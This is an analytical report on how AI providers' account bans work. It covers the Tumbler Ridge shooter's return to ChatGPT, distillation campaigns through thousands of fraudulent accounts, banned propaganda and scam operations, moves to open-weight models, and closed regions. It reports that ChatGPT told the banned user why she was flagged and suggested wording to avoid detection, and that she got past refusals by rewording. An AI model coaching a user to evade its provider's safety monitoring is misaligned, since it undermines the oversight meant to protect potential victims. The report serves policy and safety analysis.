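In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user who had been describing scenes of gun violence. She opened a second account and kept talking to ChatGPT. Eight months after the ban, she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. People dispute whether a ban was enough, but unlike in the cases of Belo and Noah, nobody disputes that OpenAI banned the right person.

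### From the flag to the attack

O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's account of the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February 2026. An automated system detected the first account and sent it to human reviewers to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They found a violation, and OpenAI closed the account. It did not tell the police because, based on what it could see at the time, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

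According to Mother Jones (2026), which draws partly on reporting by the Wall Street Journal, a group of employees debated whether to notify the police, and company leaders then decided that the case fell short of the threshold. The plaintiffs suing OpenAI claim that two employees who reviewed the account thought the user posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. They also allege that executives responsible for public relations overruled the safety team (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "completely untrue" that public relations had played any part, and no court has tested either version.

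On 10 February 2026 the attacker, who was 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home. She then killed five students and an educator at the local secondary school, and finally herself. About two dozen other people were injured. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) two days later.

The company found the second account only after the attacker's name became public, and passed it to the police as well. It already had a system for recognising people who open new accounts after a ban. O'Leary acknowledges that the system missed the attacker but doesn't explain why.

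### What is known about the second account

Mark Follman, an editor at Mother Jones, gave the first public description of the conversations in September, when he reported on "significant portions" of the attacker's chat history. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) summarises his findings. The attacker used the second account to tell ChatGPT what had happened to the first. The chatbot explained why OpenAI's systems had flagged her and suggested how to word requests to avoid another flag. It sometimes refused her later requests, but she got past many refusals by repeating or rewording what she had asked. Across the two accounts, she discussed firearms, explosives and mass killing at length. Her last exchanges, on the day of the attack, were about the timing of school shootings.

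Follman asked OpenAI whether its systems had ever flagged the second account, and the company declined to answer. If the systems did flag it, a reviewer may have treated the attacker as a new user with no history, and the remedy would be to link accounts more reliably. If they didn't, the rewording may have got past the classifiers, and linking accounts would have helped only if OpenAI had recognised her by other means, such as her device or payment details.

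It is also unknown whether the conversations helped her carry out the attack, or whether she would have done the same without them. The chat logs may soon provide more evidence. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on 3 December a federal judge in California ordered the logs to be released on 8 December, except for conversations about making weapons and explosives. OpenAI had wanted to keep all the logs sealed.

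### What the ban achieved

The ban itself is easy to defend. OpenAI's reviewers had found a violation of its rules on violence, and closing a ChatGPT account requires much less certainty than sending police to someone's home, because a novelist banned by mistake would lose only an account. The law firm representing some of the plaintiffs complains that "nothing else was done", as quoted in The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026), and doesn't object to the ban.

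There is little sign that the ban prevented any harm. At most it interrupted her use of ChatGPT for a while, and it may have made her harder to detect, since she learned that OpenAI was watching and asked the chatbot about it. A threat assessor, someone who judges whether a troubled person is likely to become violent, told Mother Jones that such people often "work around an account ban and keep going". But a ban that deterred someone from violence would never make the news, so nobody can tell from one failure how often such bans work.

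It is harder to judge whether OpenAI should have called the police, because hindsight makes the answer look obvious. The company has come close to conceding that it should have. O'Leary writes that under its current criteria it would refer the June 2025 account, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, told the town he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI hadn't alerted the police.

A referral might not have prevented the attack. The police already knew of the attacker and had gone to her home in 2023 after she started a fire while on drugs. They had also at one point confiscated guns from the house and later returned them, though she used other guns in the attack. She had also been through involuntary hospital treatment. Mother Jones concludes that it is hard to know whether one more warning would have changed anything.

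That history also strengthens the case for a referral. OpenAI's reviewers could read the conversations but presumably didn't know about the fire, the guns or the hospital. The police, who knew about the fire and the guns, didn't know about the conversations, and only OpenAI was in a position to tell them. Anyone with both sets of information would have had much better grounds for concern than OpenAI or the police had alone.

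### A looser threshold and more visits from the police

In August 2025, two months after the ban, OpenAI published a policy under which it might refer a user to the police if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". The criteria are now looser. O'Leary says they account for users who may be dangerous even if they haven't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. O'Leary also says mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases.

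She says the work with experts began "several months" before her letter, so probably before the attack. If OpenAI had adopted the new criteria by then, it could have applied them to accounts it had already banned. She doesn't say whether it tried. A provider that loosens its threshold has good reason to review its most serious old cases, because some of those people will still be dangerous and it may already have enough information to identify them.

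OpenAI also promised to get better at detecting banned users who return, prioritizing the most dangerous, and to periodically review how sensitive its automated systems should be. At the request of Canadian ministers, it agreed to set up direct contacts with the country's police so that referrals would reach the right people quickly. The letter gives no figures on how many users OpenAI refers, so it is impossible to tell how much difference the new criteria have made.

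They will send police to more people who pose no threat. Michael German, a civil liberties advocate and former FBI agent, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring "produces lots of false alarms", and that police have often reacted badly to the reports they received. OpenAI had cited the distress an unnecessary visit can cause a person and their family.

When a provider lowers its threshold for referring users to the police, the police visit more people who would not have attacked anyone. The figures below are invented to illustrate this. Suppose a provider bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, ten of the owners would go on to attack someone, and the police visit everyone the provider refers.

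| Who the provider refers | People referred | Future attackers among them | Harmless people visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only users with a credible, imminent plan | 100 | 2 | 98 |
| Also users who show other signs of danger | 1,000 | 6 | 994 |
| Everyone it bans for violent content | 10,000 | 10 | 9,990 |

Moving from the strictest rule to the middle one reaches four more attackers and adds 896 visits to harmless people, or 224 for each attacker. Moving from the middle rule to referring everyone reaches the last four attackers and adds about 9,000 needless visits, or about 2,250 for each attacker. If a visit stops one attacker in four, each change prevents one attack.

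The harm a referral does depends a lot on who responds to it. Many people would accept 896 awkward conversations on a doorstep to prevent a school shooting, but they might feel differently if the visits meant armed officers confronting people in a mental health crisis. Threat assessment teams combine police and mental health expertise, and they gather information from more than one source before deciding how to intervene. A provider that could refer someone to such a team could justify a lower threshold for referral than one that could only call emergency services.

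A count of visits would miss some of the harm. A teenager with frightening thoughts may stop mentioning them to a chatbot if that could bring the police, and may not tell anyone else. OpenAI gave a similar reason in August 2025 for not referring users to the police when they were at risk of harming only themselves, citing the "uniquely private nature" of conversations with ChatGPT. But these users are hard to separate from those who might harm others, because many people who commit mass shootings are also suicidal.

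### Keeping the account open under watch

OpenAI's old threshold for calling the police, an imminent threat, worked badly with a ban. The reviewers may well have been right that nothing was imminent, since the attack came eight months after they looked at the account. But a company that waits for an imminent threat needs to keep watching in case one develops. After closing the account, OpenAI could no longer watch her, because it couldn't recognise her when she came back.

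Any provider that bans a user faces the same problem. The user may return under another name, as organised operators do in large numbers, or go to a competitor that knows nothing about them. FATF had a similar worry about customers dropped by banks. A Canadian law enforcement source thought OpenAI had been trying to limit its corporate risk, and described the attitude as "better to cut ties" and let the person use another chatbot.

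A provider could instead leave the account open and watch it. It could switch the user to a stricter version of the model that wouldn't discuss weapons or attacks, and have the same reviewer read new conversations each week. If the user named a school or a date, the reviewer would have months of context and could call the police that day.

The most serious objection is that the provider would be knowingly serving someone it suspected of planning a murder, and the model might help. Chat logs obtained by a Florida television station show that the man accused of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University asked ChatGPT how to operate a shotgun three minutes before he began firing, and got an answer. Even replies that contain nothing useful can do harm. One threat assessor told Mother Jones that getting technical information from a chatbot gives insecure people "a feeling of power". If OpenAI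 had deliberately left the Tumbler Ridge account open, the families would now have a stronger case against it.

Stricter settings would reduce that danger, but they might also reveal the surveillance. A user whose requests are suddenly refused may guess why and leave, and then the provider can no longer monitor them anyway.

Watching users also invades their privacy. Most of the people watched would be harmless, and a stranger would spend months secretly reading what they wrote about their families, health and sex lives. A ban is more open, because the user at least finds out about it. A provider also can't watch everyone equally. Mother Jones reports that more than 9 million people use ChatGPT through business plans whose terms largely keep their conversations from OpenAI, and a source in the AI industry called those accounts "a total blind spot".

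Watching a user also achieves nothing unless the provider is willing to act on what it sees. In a case this alarming, closing the account and referring the user to the police would probably be better than a silent ban or months of silent observation. The police can talk to the family and the school, and a court can authorise them to see more. Observation makes more sense for a short period, in the few cases where reviewers are worried but don't yet have enough evidence to justify a referral.

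### Lawsuits and a bill in Parliament

Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in California in April, and 30 people who had been at the school followed in September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation. Kwon said the company would "continue to engage in good faith". Including suits from the province and the school district, there were 41 by November, according to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026).

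The central legal question is whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone. California requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues that OpenAI had a similar duty because ChatGPT served some users, including the attacker, as a kind of therapist. On 18 November, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss every suit, arguing that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist and that the US Constitution protects conversations with a chatbot as it does books and video games. OpenAI can consistently say that it would now refer such a user and that the law doesn't require it to, but without a legal duty it could change its policy again. The December order on the chat logs didn't settle whether OpenAI had a duty to warn.

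British Columbia's privacy commissioner is investigating and has ordered OpenAI to produce documents. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

The federal government introduced an online safety bill on 10 June. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would require operators of chatbots that can simulate a human relationship to take measures "to ensure intervention in crisis situations", and would create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce this. It wouldn't require them to search for harmful content, but that exemption would have made no difference in June 2025, because OpenAI's systems had already found the conversations.

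The bill may not have required a call to the police either. According to The Legal 500's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)*, the bill's transparency rules require companies to publish their policies and statistics, not to report individual incidents. Much depends on regulations the government has yet to write, including the definition of a crisis. According to GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers, the commission could issue guidance on when to contact the police, and companies that broke the law could face penalties of up to C$20 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

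British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted. Others worry about going too far. Owen and Hayes, in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, want Canada to regulate chatbots, but they warn that prioritizing reporting would raise privacy and constitutional problems while neglecting how companies design their products. An Epoch Times article on the bill objects that unclear duties and large penalties would give companies a strong incentive to be cautious in ways that hurt their users. The Department of Justice Canada's statement on the bill's constitutional effects, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill may affect.

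The worry about incentives also applies to the lawsuits. If courts or regulators punish a company for failing to report an attacker, but nobody can hold it liable for sending police to a harmless person, it will report too many people, just as a bank that fears a fine drops too many customers. The new commission could counter this by specifying both when a company should call the police and when it should not.

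## Banned operators who return or change models

The Tumbler Ridge attacker got back into ChatGPT with one new account. A company, a scam centre or a government propaganda office can open thousands of accounts and pay people to keep the work going. Anthropic and OpenAI have described what some of these operators did after a ban. Their reports cover only the operators they caught, so they don't show how often a ban made an operator give up or how often one came back unnoticed.

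### Distillation through thousands of accounts

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. Developers often do it with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the details behind the company's February accusation that three Chinese developers did it to Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges:

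| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic thinks it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision and use of software tools |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools |

Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the developers went through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and its traffic included requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network opened another.

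These figures come from Anthropic, which says it identified each developer with high confidence from technical records, in some cases with help from other companies that had seen the same activity. TechInformed reported at the time that none of the three had responded publicly. Anthropic competes with them, and it used the announcement to argue for American export controls on AI chips. A memo from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai also points out this connection.

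In a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) have since made similar accusations against the same three developers, as well as Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies date DeepSeek's distillation to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of the models it copied includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. The advisory therefore supports the general accusation better than the particulars.

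The February bans don't seem to have ended the practice. In *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*, Сизов (2026) writes that in September Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns. Anthropic attributed 151 million of these exchanges to Alibaba, which it dated from May to July. The other campaigns account for nearly 50 million, about three times the February total.

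Two of the developers accused in February, Moonshot and DeepSeek, were also back. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that they had passed their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own. The American agencies say Moonshot trained its Kimi-K3 model on data from Claude Fable 5, which appears to have been released after the February bans.

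Part of the increase could come from better detection. The two totals may also overlap, because Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026. But Alibaba's exchanges all came after February. Osmonbekov's *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (2026) reports that by June Anthropic was asking the US government for help. It probably would not have needed that help if bans had been enough. As EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out, none of this shows how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI in general.

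### What it costs to replace an account

A ban makes distillation more expensive, but the added cost depends on how much data the developer collects before each ban. In an invented example, a developer wants 16 million exchanges and pays $5 for each new account.

| Exchanges before each ban | Accounts needed | Cost of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16,000 | $80,000 |
| 100 | 160,000 | $800,000 |
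| 10 | 1.6 million | $8 million |

The real average in February was about 670 exchanges per account, close to the top row. A company that spends millions training a model would barely notice $80,000. It might notice $8 million, and its engineers would also face constant interruptions.

The bottom row is also the worst for honest users, because a provider that bans accounts after ten exchanges has seen very little of what each user is doing. Anthropic gives the example of an ordinary request for data analysis that becomes suspicious only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of connected accounts. The provider would also report 1.6 million bans instead of 16,000, even if the developer ended up with the same data.

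Banning a reseller's accounts also cuts off its other customers, who may include legitimate researchers. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because fraudsters most often exploited those routes. Students and small companies now face stricter checks because of misuse by much larger companies.

Another approach, which the American agencies recommend, is to alter answers subtly when a provider suspects distillation, so that they are less useful for training. Anthropic is working on something similar and says it wants to avoid making Claude worse for legitimate customers. Operators wouldn't know that the provider had detected them, so they would have less reason to open new accounts. But a researcher flagged by mistake may never find out that the answers are slightly worse. If Anthropic banned the researcher's account instead,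 the researcher could at least appeal.

### What OpenAI's banned operators did next

OpenAI's bans mostly concern propaganda, scams and hacking. Its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) says the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. Several of them returned or carried on elsewhere.

The clearest example is Stop News, a Russian operation that posted propaganda on websites posing as African and British news outlets. OpenAI exposed it in October 2024 and later banned a second set of accounts that were trying to continue it. This time the operators generated far fewer images with ChatGPT and used it to write scripts for short videos that they apparently made with other companies' models. The French government agency VIGINUM found that the operation's use of AI-generated images had "fallen drastically" after OpenAI and Meta published their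 reports.

This is the best evidence in OpenAI's reports that exposure and bans hampered an operator, though they may only have pushed it from pictures to video. Its audience was small in any case. Its main X account had 172 followers in August 2025, and 50 YouTube videos had about 255,000 views in total. OpenAI lowered its rating of the operation's impact because VIGINUM and other researchers had found that some partnerships with British websites, on which OpenAI had based its original rating, were probably fictional.

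In 2024, OpenAI disrupted an influence operation it called A2Z, and the following year it linked the same actor to an operation that Anthropic had found using Claude. The actor may have moved to Claude because OpenAI banned it, or it may have been using both companies' models all along. OpenAI couldn't have made the connection if Anthropic hadn't published its findings.

OpenAI says scam centres also "very often" respond to disruption by trying again with some changes to avoid detection. After WhatsApp banned the fake investment groups of one centre, probably in Cambodia, the scammers kept going and told their targets that a competitor had falsely reported them.

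Some operations could continue without the model after a ban. OpenAI banned a Chinese network it called Nine—emdash Line, which had used ChatGPT to write posts about the Philippines, Vietnam and Hong Kong. The Philippine news site Philstar later found that some of the network's X accounts were still posting. An account in another Chinese operation also posted images that Nine—emdash Line had used. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) treats the shared images as suggestive, but not proof, of a connection between the two operations.

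### A campaign that went ahead after a refusal

In October 2025, a user connected to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that about two weeks later the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. Other people had apparently carried out the plan without ChatGPT, and OpenAI found matching hashtags and cartoons on several sites.

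The refusal didn't stop the campaign, but the campaign seems to have had little effect. The videos OpenAI found had single-digit views, and most of the posts on X had no engagement. According to the user, social media companies took down almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. In another update, the user recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 had more than 300 shares or comments.

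Propagandists need an audience more than they need text. In a separate Russian case, one prompt produced seven short posts, and six of them appeared on X under different accounts. One got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, and another got 57 views on an account with 827 followers. Closing the large account would have hurt the operation much more than closing the ChatGPT account used to write its posts.

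The Takaichi case also complicates the argument for immediate bans. The user could still log in after the refusal, which is how OpenAI learned that the campaign had gone ahead. The user's updates described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics for harassing dissidents, and OpenAI matched some of these claims to real activity online. If OpenAI had banned the user immediately in mid-October, it would not have seen the later updates. There is no sign that OpenAI left the account open on purpose, but it gained the kind of information a provider might hope to get by briefly watching a suspect.

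### What a provider learns from a ban

Many of OpenAI's investigations have been useful for reasons largely unrelated to cutting off access. The company began investigating a Russian operation aimed at Africa after a tip from Meta, which banned the operation's Facebook pages. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a scam network in Poipet, Cambodia, that OpenAI found through a tip from WhatsApp. OpenAI banned the network's accounts, shared its findings with other companies and the authorities, and took steps to make it harder for the scammers to return. It gave no figures on whether those steps worked.

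Some of the people in that network may have been working there against their will. Their conversations mentioned debts to the employer, attempts to escape and what appeared to be detention, which fits other reports of trafficked workers in the region's scam centres. OpenAI couldn't establish what had happened to any one person. A ban is unlikely to deter workers forced to run scams, and their conversations may be more useful to the police than closing their accounts.

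An investigation can also uncover much more than the misuse that started it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how a few AI-written social media posts led the company to a fake think tank with a fairly small audience. The think tank had copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that made Russia look good.

OpenAI revealed a larger operation in October in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. Russian operators had set up a research centre in Latin America and hired local people who apparently didn't know who they were working for. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that OpenAI put the operation in Category 5 on a six-level impact scale, higher than any it had previously disrupted. OpenAI doesn't serve Russia, but the operators had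 gained access by disguising their location.

The ban itself probably did the operators little harm. They used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors, and much of what the centre published appeared to be original work by its employees (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). Publicity was a more serious threat because the operation depended on hiding who ran it. The operators can write their own reports, but they will find it harder to persuade local researchers and journalists to trust the same centre again.

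OpenAI judges its own success in all these cases, and it has an interest in showing that its investigators are effective. Independent work, such as VIGINUM's finding about Stop News, supports parts of OpenAI's account. Nobody outside the company can check how many operations its investigators missed.

### Moving to open-weight models

An operator can escape bans altogether by running an open-weight model on its own computers. The Chinese user in the Takaichi case claimed that teams in one province had experimented with two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, but OpenAI couldn't confirm this. In October 2025, OpenAI described Chinese-speaking hackers who asked ChatGPT how they might use DeepSeek to automate more of their phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening malware). OpenAI didn't know whether they had gone ahead.

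In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported malware called LAMEHUG that used a version of Qwen2.5 to write commands for infected computers. CERT-UA linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to the Russian military hacking group APT28. Qwen2.5 is an open-weight model, but the hackers reached it through Hugging Face's hosted service, so Hugging Face could still have cut them off.

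A provider can't monitor or cut off an operator who runs a model on their own machine. OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking group that OpenAI banned for using ChatGPT to improve Windows malware, fix code and set up the systems for controlling infected computers. If the group had used its own copy of a model, it could have retrained the model to refuse less. No provider would have had a log of the work, noticed a pattern, warned another company or closed the account. Investigators would have had to wait for the malware to appear somewhere else.

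Open-weight models may also refuse less to begin with. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*. It found that when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This is only partly a comparison of open and hosted models, because the American models included gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. A developer can give a downloadable model strong safeguards but can't stop someone from removing them.

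Distillation could make this problem worse. Anthropic argues that a model trained on Claude's answers is unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards, and that the danger grows if its developer then releases it for anyone to download. If so, failing to keep distillers out makes it easier for other banned users to find a substitute. But Anthropic's announcement doesn't include tests of the models it says were distilled, and DeepSeek's poor result could have other causes.

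Not all misusers have switched to other models. The two Chinese operations that OpenAI exposed in June 2026 used ChatGPT to criticise American AI policy, although they could have used Chinese models and had to hide their location to use it. OpenAI doesn't know why they chose ChatGPT. Hosted models may write better English or take less effort to use. An operator who goes to that trouble presumably loses something when the account is closed.

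How much a banned operator loses by switching to an open-weight model depends partly on the task. In the hacking cases from October 2025, OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given the attackers abilities they couldn't have found elsewhere. The attackers had mostly used the models to save time on translation, debugging and routine code, and an open-weight model can replace that sort of help fairly well. A ban would matter more if the hosted model could do something that no open-weight model could.

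### How users behaved after Reddit's bans

Providers could measure displacement by tracking a whole group of banned users, but none has published such a study. The closest research is on social media.

In 2015, the discussion site Reddit closed two forums, one for mocking fat people and one for racism. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) used more than 100 million posts and comments to compare the forums' members with similar users elsewhere on the site. More members than expected stopped using Reddit. Those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%, and the forums they moved to didn't become noticeably more hateful.

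The study couldn't follow people who left Reddit. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2021) followed two communities that set up their own websites after Reddit restricted or banned them. Both had fewer posts, active users and newcomers after the move. One, made up of Donald Trump supporters, also showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation, so Reddit's action may have left it with a more extreme core.

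Bans on AI accounts probably deter people less than bans from Reddit do. A Reddit user who moves to an obscure website loses readers and friends, who are much of the reason for posting. Someone who uses a chatbot to write scam messages can switch to another one without anyone else having to move. These studies also cover ordinary people with time on their hands, not paid staff, so their results apply more to casual misusers than to scam centres or states.

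### Who gives up and who only loses time

A ban is most likely to stop people who had little commitment to the misuse. Someone who loses an account full of useful notes after trying to write a fake invoice may well decide it wasn't worth it. There is no direct evidence for this in AI, because providers don't report how many banned users return, but the Reddit results suggest it.

Scam centres and paid propagandists earn profits or salaries from their work, so they come back or find another tool. A ban delays them, adds some cost and sometimes makes them change their methods. It may barely affect a government that has its own copies of open-weight models, unless the provider also exposes the operation or social media companies take down the accounts that spread its posts.

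Distillers are the least likely to switch to another provider, because they want the answers of one particular model. When a new version of Claude was released, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A provider can make distillers' work slower and more expensive, but they will keep buying accounts as long as the answers are worth more than the accounts cost.

A short delay can still justify a ban if the provider is nearly certain that it has the right person. If a scam centre would have used an account for 100 days and a ban interrupts it for one, the ban prevents about 1% of the harm. In the earlier fraud example, where the provider was only 47% sure, a ban had to prevent 28% of the harm to be worthwhile. If an investigation raises that certainty to 99%, while the harm is still $2,000 and a mistake still costs $500, the ban only has to prevent 0.25% of the harm.

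## Closed regions and the resale of access

The resellers that ran thousands of Claude accounts for Chinese AI developers also had other customers. Many people who buy resold access live in places that American providers don't serve. A student there who uses a model for help with an English abstract breaks the same rule as an intelligence agency. Some people in these places switch to a local model, while others pay a stranger for access and may not get the model they asked for.

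### Where the main providers don't offer service

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish lists of the places they serve and treat everywhere else as closed. The table compares OpenAI's API list from about May 2026 with Google's Gemini API list from June. The Claude column relies mainly on *美国公司禁止俄中等国公司使用Claude* (2026), in which Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, named countries missing from Anthropic's list in November.

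| Place | OpenAI's API | Gemini API | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Hong Kong, Macao | Closed | Closed | Closed in April |
| Venezuela | Closed | Open | Closed |
| Afghanistan, Myanmar | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Yemen | Open | Open | Closed |

The seven countries in the first row have about 1.7 billion people, more than four-fifths of them in China.

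The entry for Hong Kong and Macao comes from an April version of Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?*. That version also left out Ethiopia, Somalia, Sudan, Libya, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which were all on OpenAI's and Google's lists a month or two later. Claude was available in Ethiopia by May, according to Addis Insight's *Claude AI Expands Access to Ethiopia* (2026). A country's absence from a list therefore doesn't necessarily mean the provider considers its people dangerous.

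The rules also affect people who live outside the closed countries. Under *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, OpenAI will block anyone who uses a payment method from an unsupported country, so a Chinese student in Berlin could lose access by paying with a bank card from home. Customers from supported countries may have trouble logging in while they travel in a closed one, and sometimes still get an error after they return. OpenAI advises them to clear their browser's cache and cookies. These travellers are false positives, since OpenAI is willing to serve them.

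Google suggests that people outside the places it lists for the Gemini API try using it through Vertex AI, its cloud platform, so some of them may still have official access.

### Why these places are closed

Anthropic cites "legal, regulatory, and security risks" as its reasons for closing regions. It argued in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that governments such as China's can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that access to Claude could help their armed forces. It also feared distillation. The announcement tightened the rules on who owns a customer, but the same reasons apply to the closed regions. OpenAI and Google give no reasons alongside their lists.

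Some of the closures follow from American law. Sanctions restrict business with Cuba, Iran and North Korea, and ignoring them can be expensive, as BNP Paribas's penalty shows. The government can also order a closure directly. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, reports that the government told Anthropic in June to bar foreign nationals from two models. Anthropic called the order disproportionate but disabled both models worldwide.

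The law doesn't explain every gap, though. All three companies are American, yet Google serves Venezuela but not Afghanistan, and OpenAI does the reverse. Anthropic's argument about intelligence services and distillation fits China much better than Yemen. A small, poor country may simply bring in too little money to pay for the legal work of serving it, which is also why many correspondent banks left such countries. None of the companies has given this reason, but it would explain why Anthropic was slower than its larger rivals to open in parts of Africa.

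The government of a closed region may also object to the service. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, point out that China has its own restrictions on ChatGPT. Even if OpenAI added China to its list of supported countries, it would have to comply with Chinese law to offer the service openly, which could mean censoring answers or giving the authorities access to users' data. The Chinese government is therefore partly responsible for the closure.

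### OpenAI's block of July 2024

OpenAI had never officially offered its API in China, but for a long time it did little to stop developers there from using it. It blocked requests when it detected a virtual private network or a similar disguise, but it enforced even that limit lightly, according to a Chinese newspaper cited in *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere*.

In June 2024, OpenAI told developers by email that it would start blocking API traffic from unsupported places on 9 July. In *OpenAI to further block access by mainland China, Hong Kong-based developers*, Chen expected the move to hurt Chinese companies that had built services on OpenAI's models.

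How much OpenAI's block hurt Chinese developers depended on where their software ran. The easiest way for a provider to locate a customer is by IP address, the number that identifies a machine's connection to the internet. If a Shanghai company runs its app on a server in Singapore, OpenAI sees a request from Singapore. Caixin Global (2024) reported that Chinese developers who used overseas servers noticed no immediate effect. The block would have first affected those who connected from China without hiding their location.

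Chinese model companies immediately tried to win these customers. Baidu offered to move them to its own model, Ernie, for free, and to match their OpenAI usage with extra tokens, the units of text that providers bill for (Daily Sabah). It still charged for further training and custom development (TechNode, 2024). Alibaba offered 22 million free tokens, and a start-up called Zhipu offered 150 million (TechNode, 2024). Tencent gave new users 100 million, according to Daily Mirror's *Chinese developers scramble as OpenAI blocks access in China*.

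Baptista and Mo (2024) reported in *Chinese AI firms woo OpenAI users as U.S. company plans API restrictions* that Alibaba also advertised a model it said cost much less than OpenAI's GPT-4. In *Alibaba, Baidu, Other Chinese AI Firms Rush to Fill Gap*, Yicai Global counted nearly ten other developers offering discounts to users who switched.

The clearest difference between the two kinds of exclusion is that Dahabshiil and Tawakal couldn't find another bank after Barclays dropped them, whereas about ten companies competed for the Chinese developers' business. An ordinary app, such as one that summarises customer complaints, may have lost nothing by switching to a somewhat weaker, cheaper model.

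The offers show that the companies wanted the customers, but not how many customers switched. The Daily Mirror article suggested that the block might speed up the development of Chinese AI, which seems plausible, because paying users bring a company both income and experience. Any such effect would be hard to measure, since China already had an estimated 130 or more large language models, and their makers were competing hard before OpenAI's email. Still, Zhipu's GLM family later included the model that Hugging Face's staff used after hosted models refused to help them.

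### ChatGPT in scientific papers from closed countries

Opening an early ChatGPT account required a phone number and an IP address from a supported country. Bao and colleagues looked for traces of ChatGPT in preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, to test whether this requirement kept out scientists in other countries.

Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate". The researchers had ChatGPT polish thousands of abstracts from before its release, then trained a classifier to tell the originals from the polished versions. On abstracts it hadn't seen, the classifier was right about 97% of the time in biology and medicine, and 94% of the time on papers from arXiv, a server that mostly covers computing, mathematics and physics. The researchers then ran it on preprints posted up to March 2024.

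By August 2023, the classifier was flagging about 12.6% of preprints as written with ChatGPT's help. It also flagged 2% to 4.5% of preprints written before ChatGPT existed, so the true share was probably nearer 10%. It flagged 22.3% of preprints from China, where ChatGPT was unavailable, twice the 11.1% for countries where ChatGPT was available.

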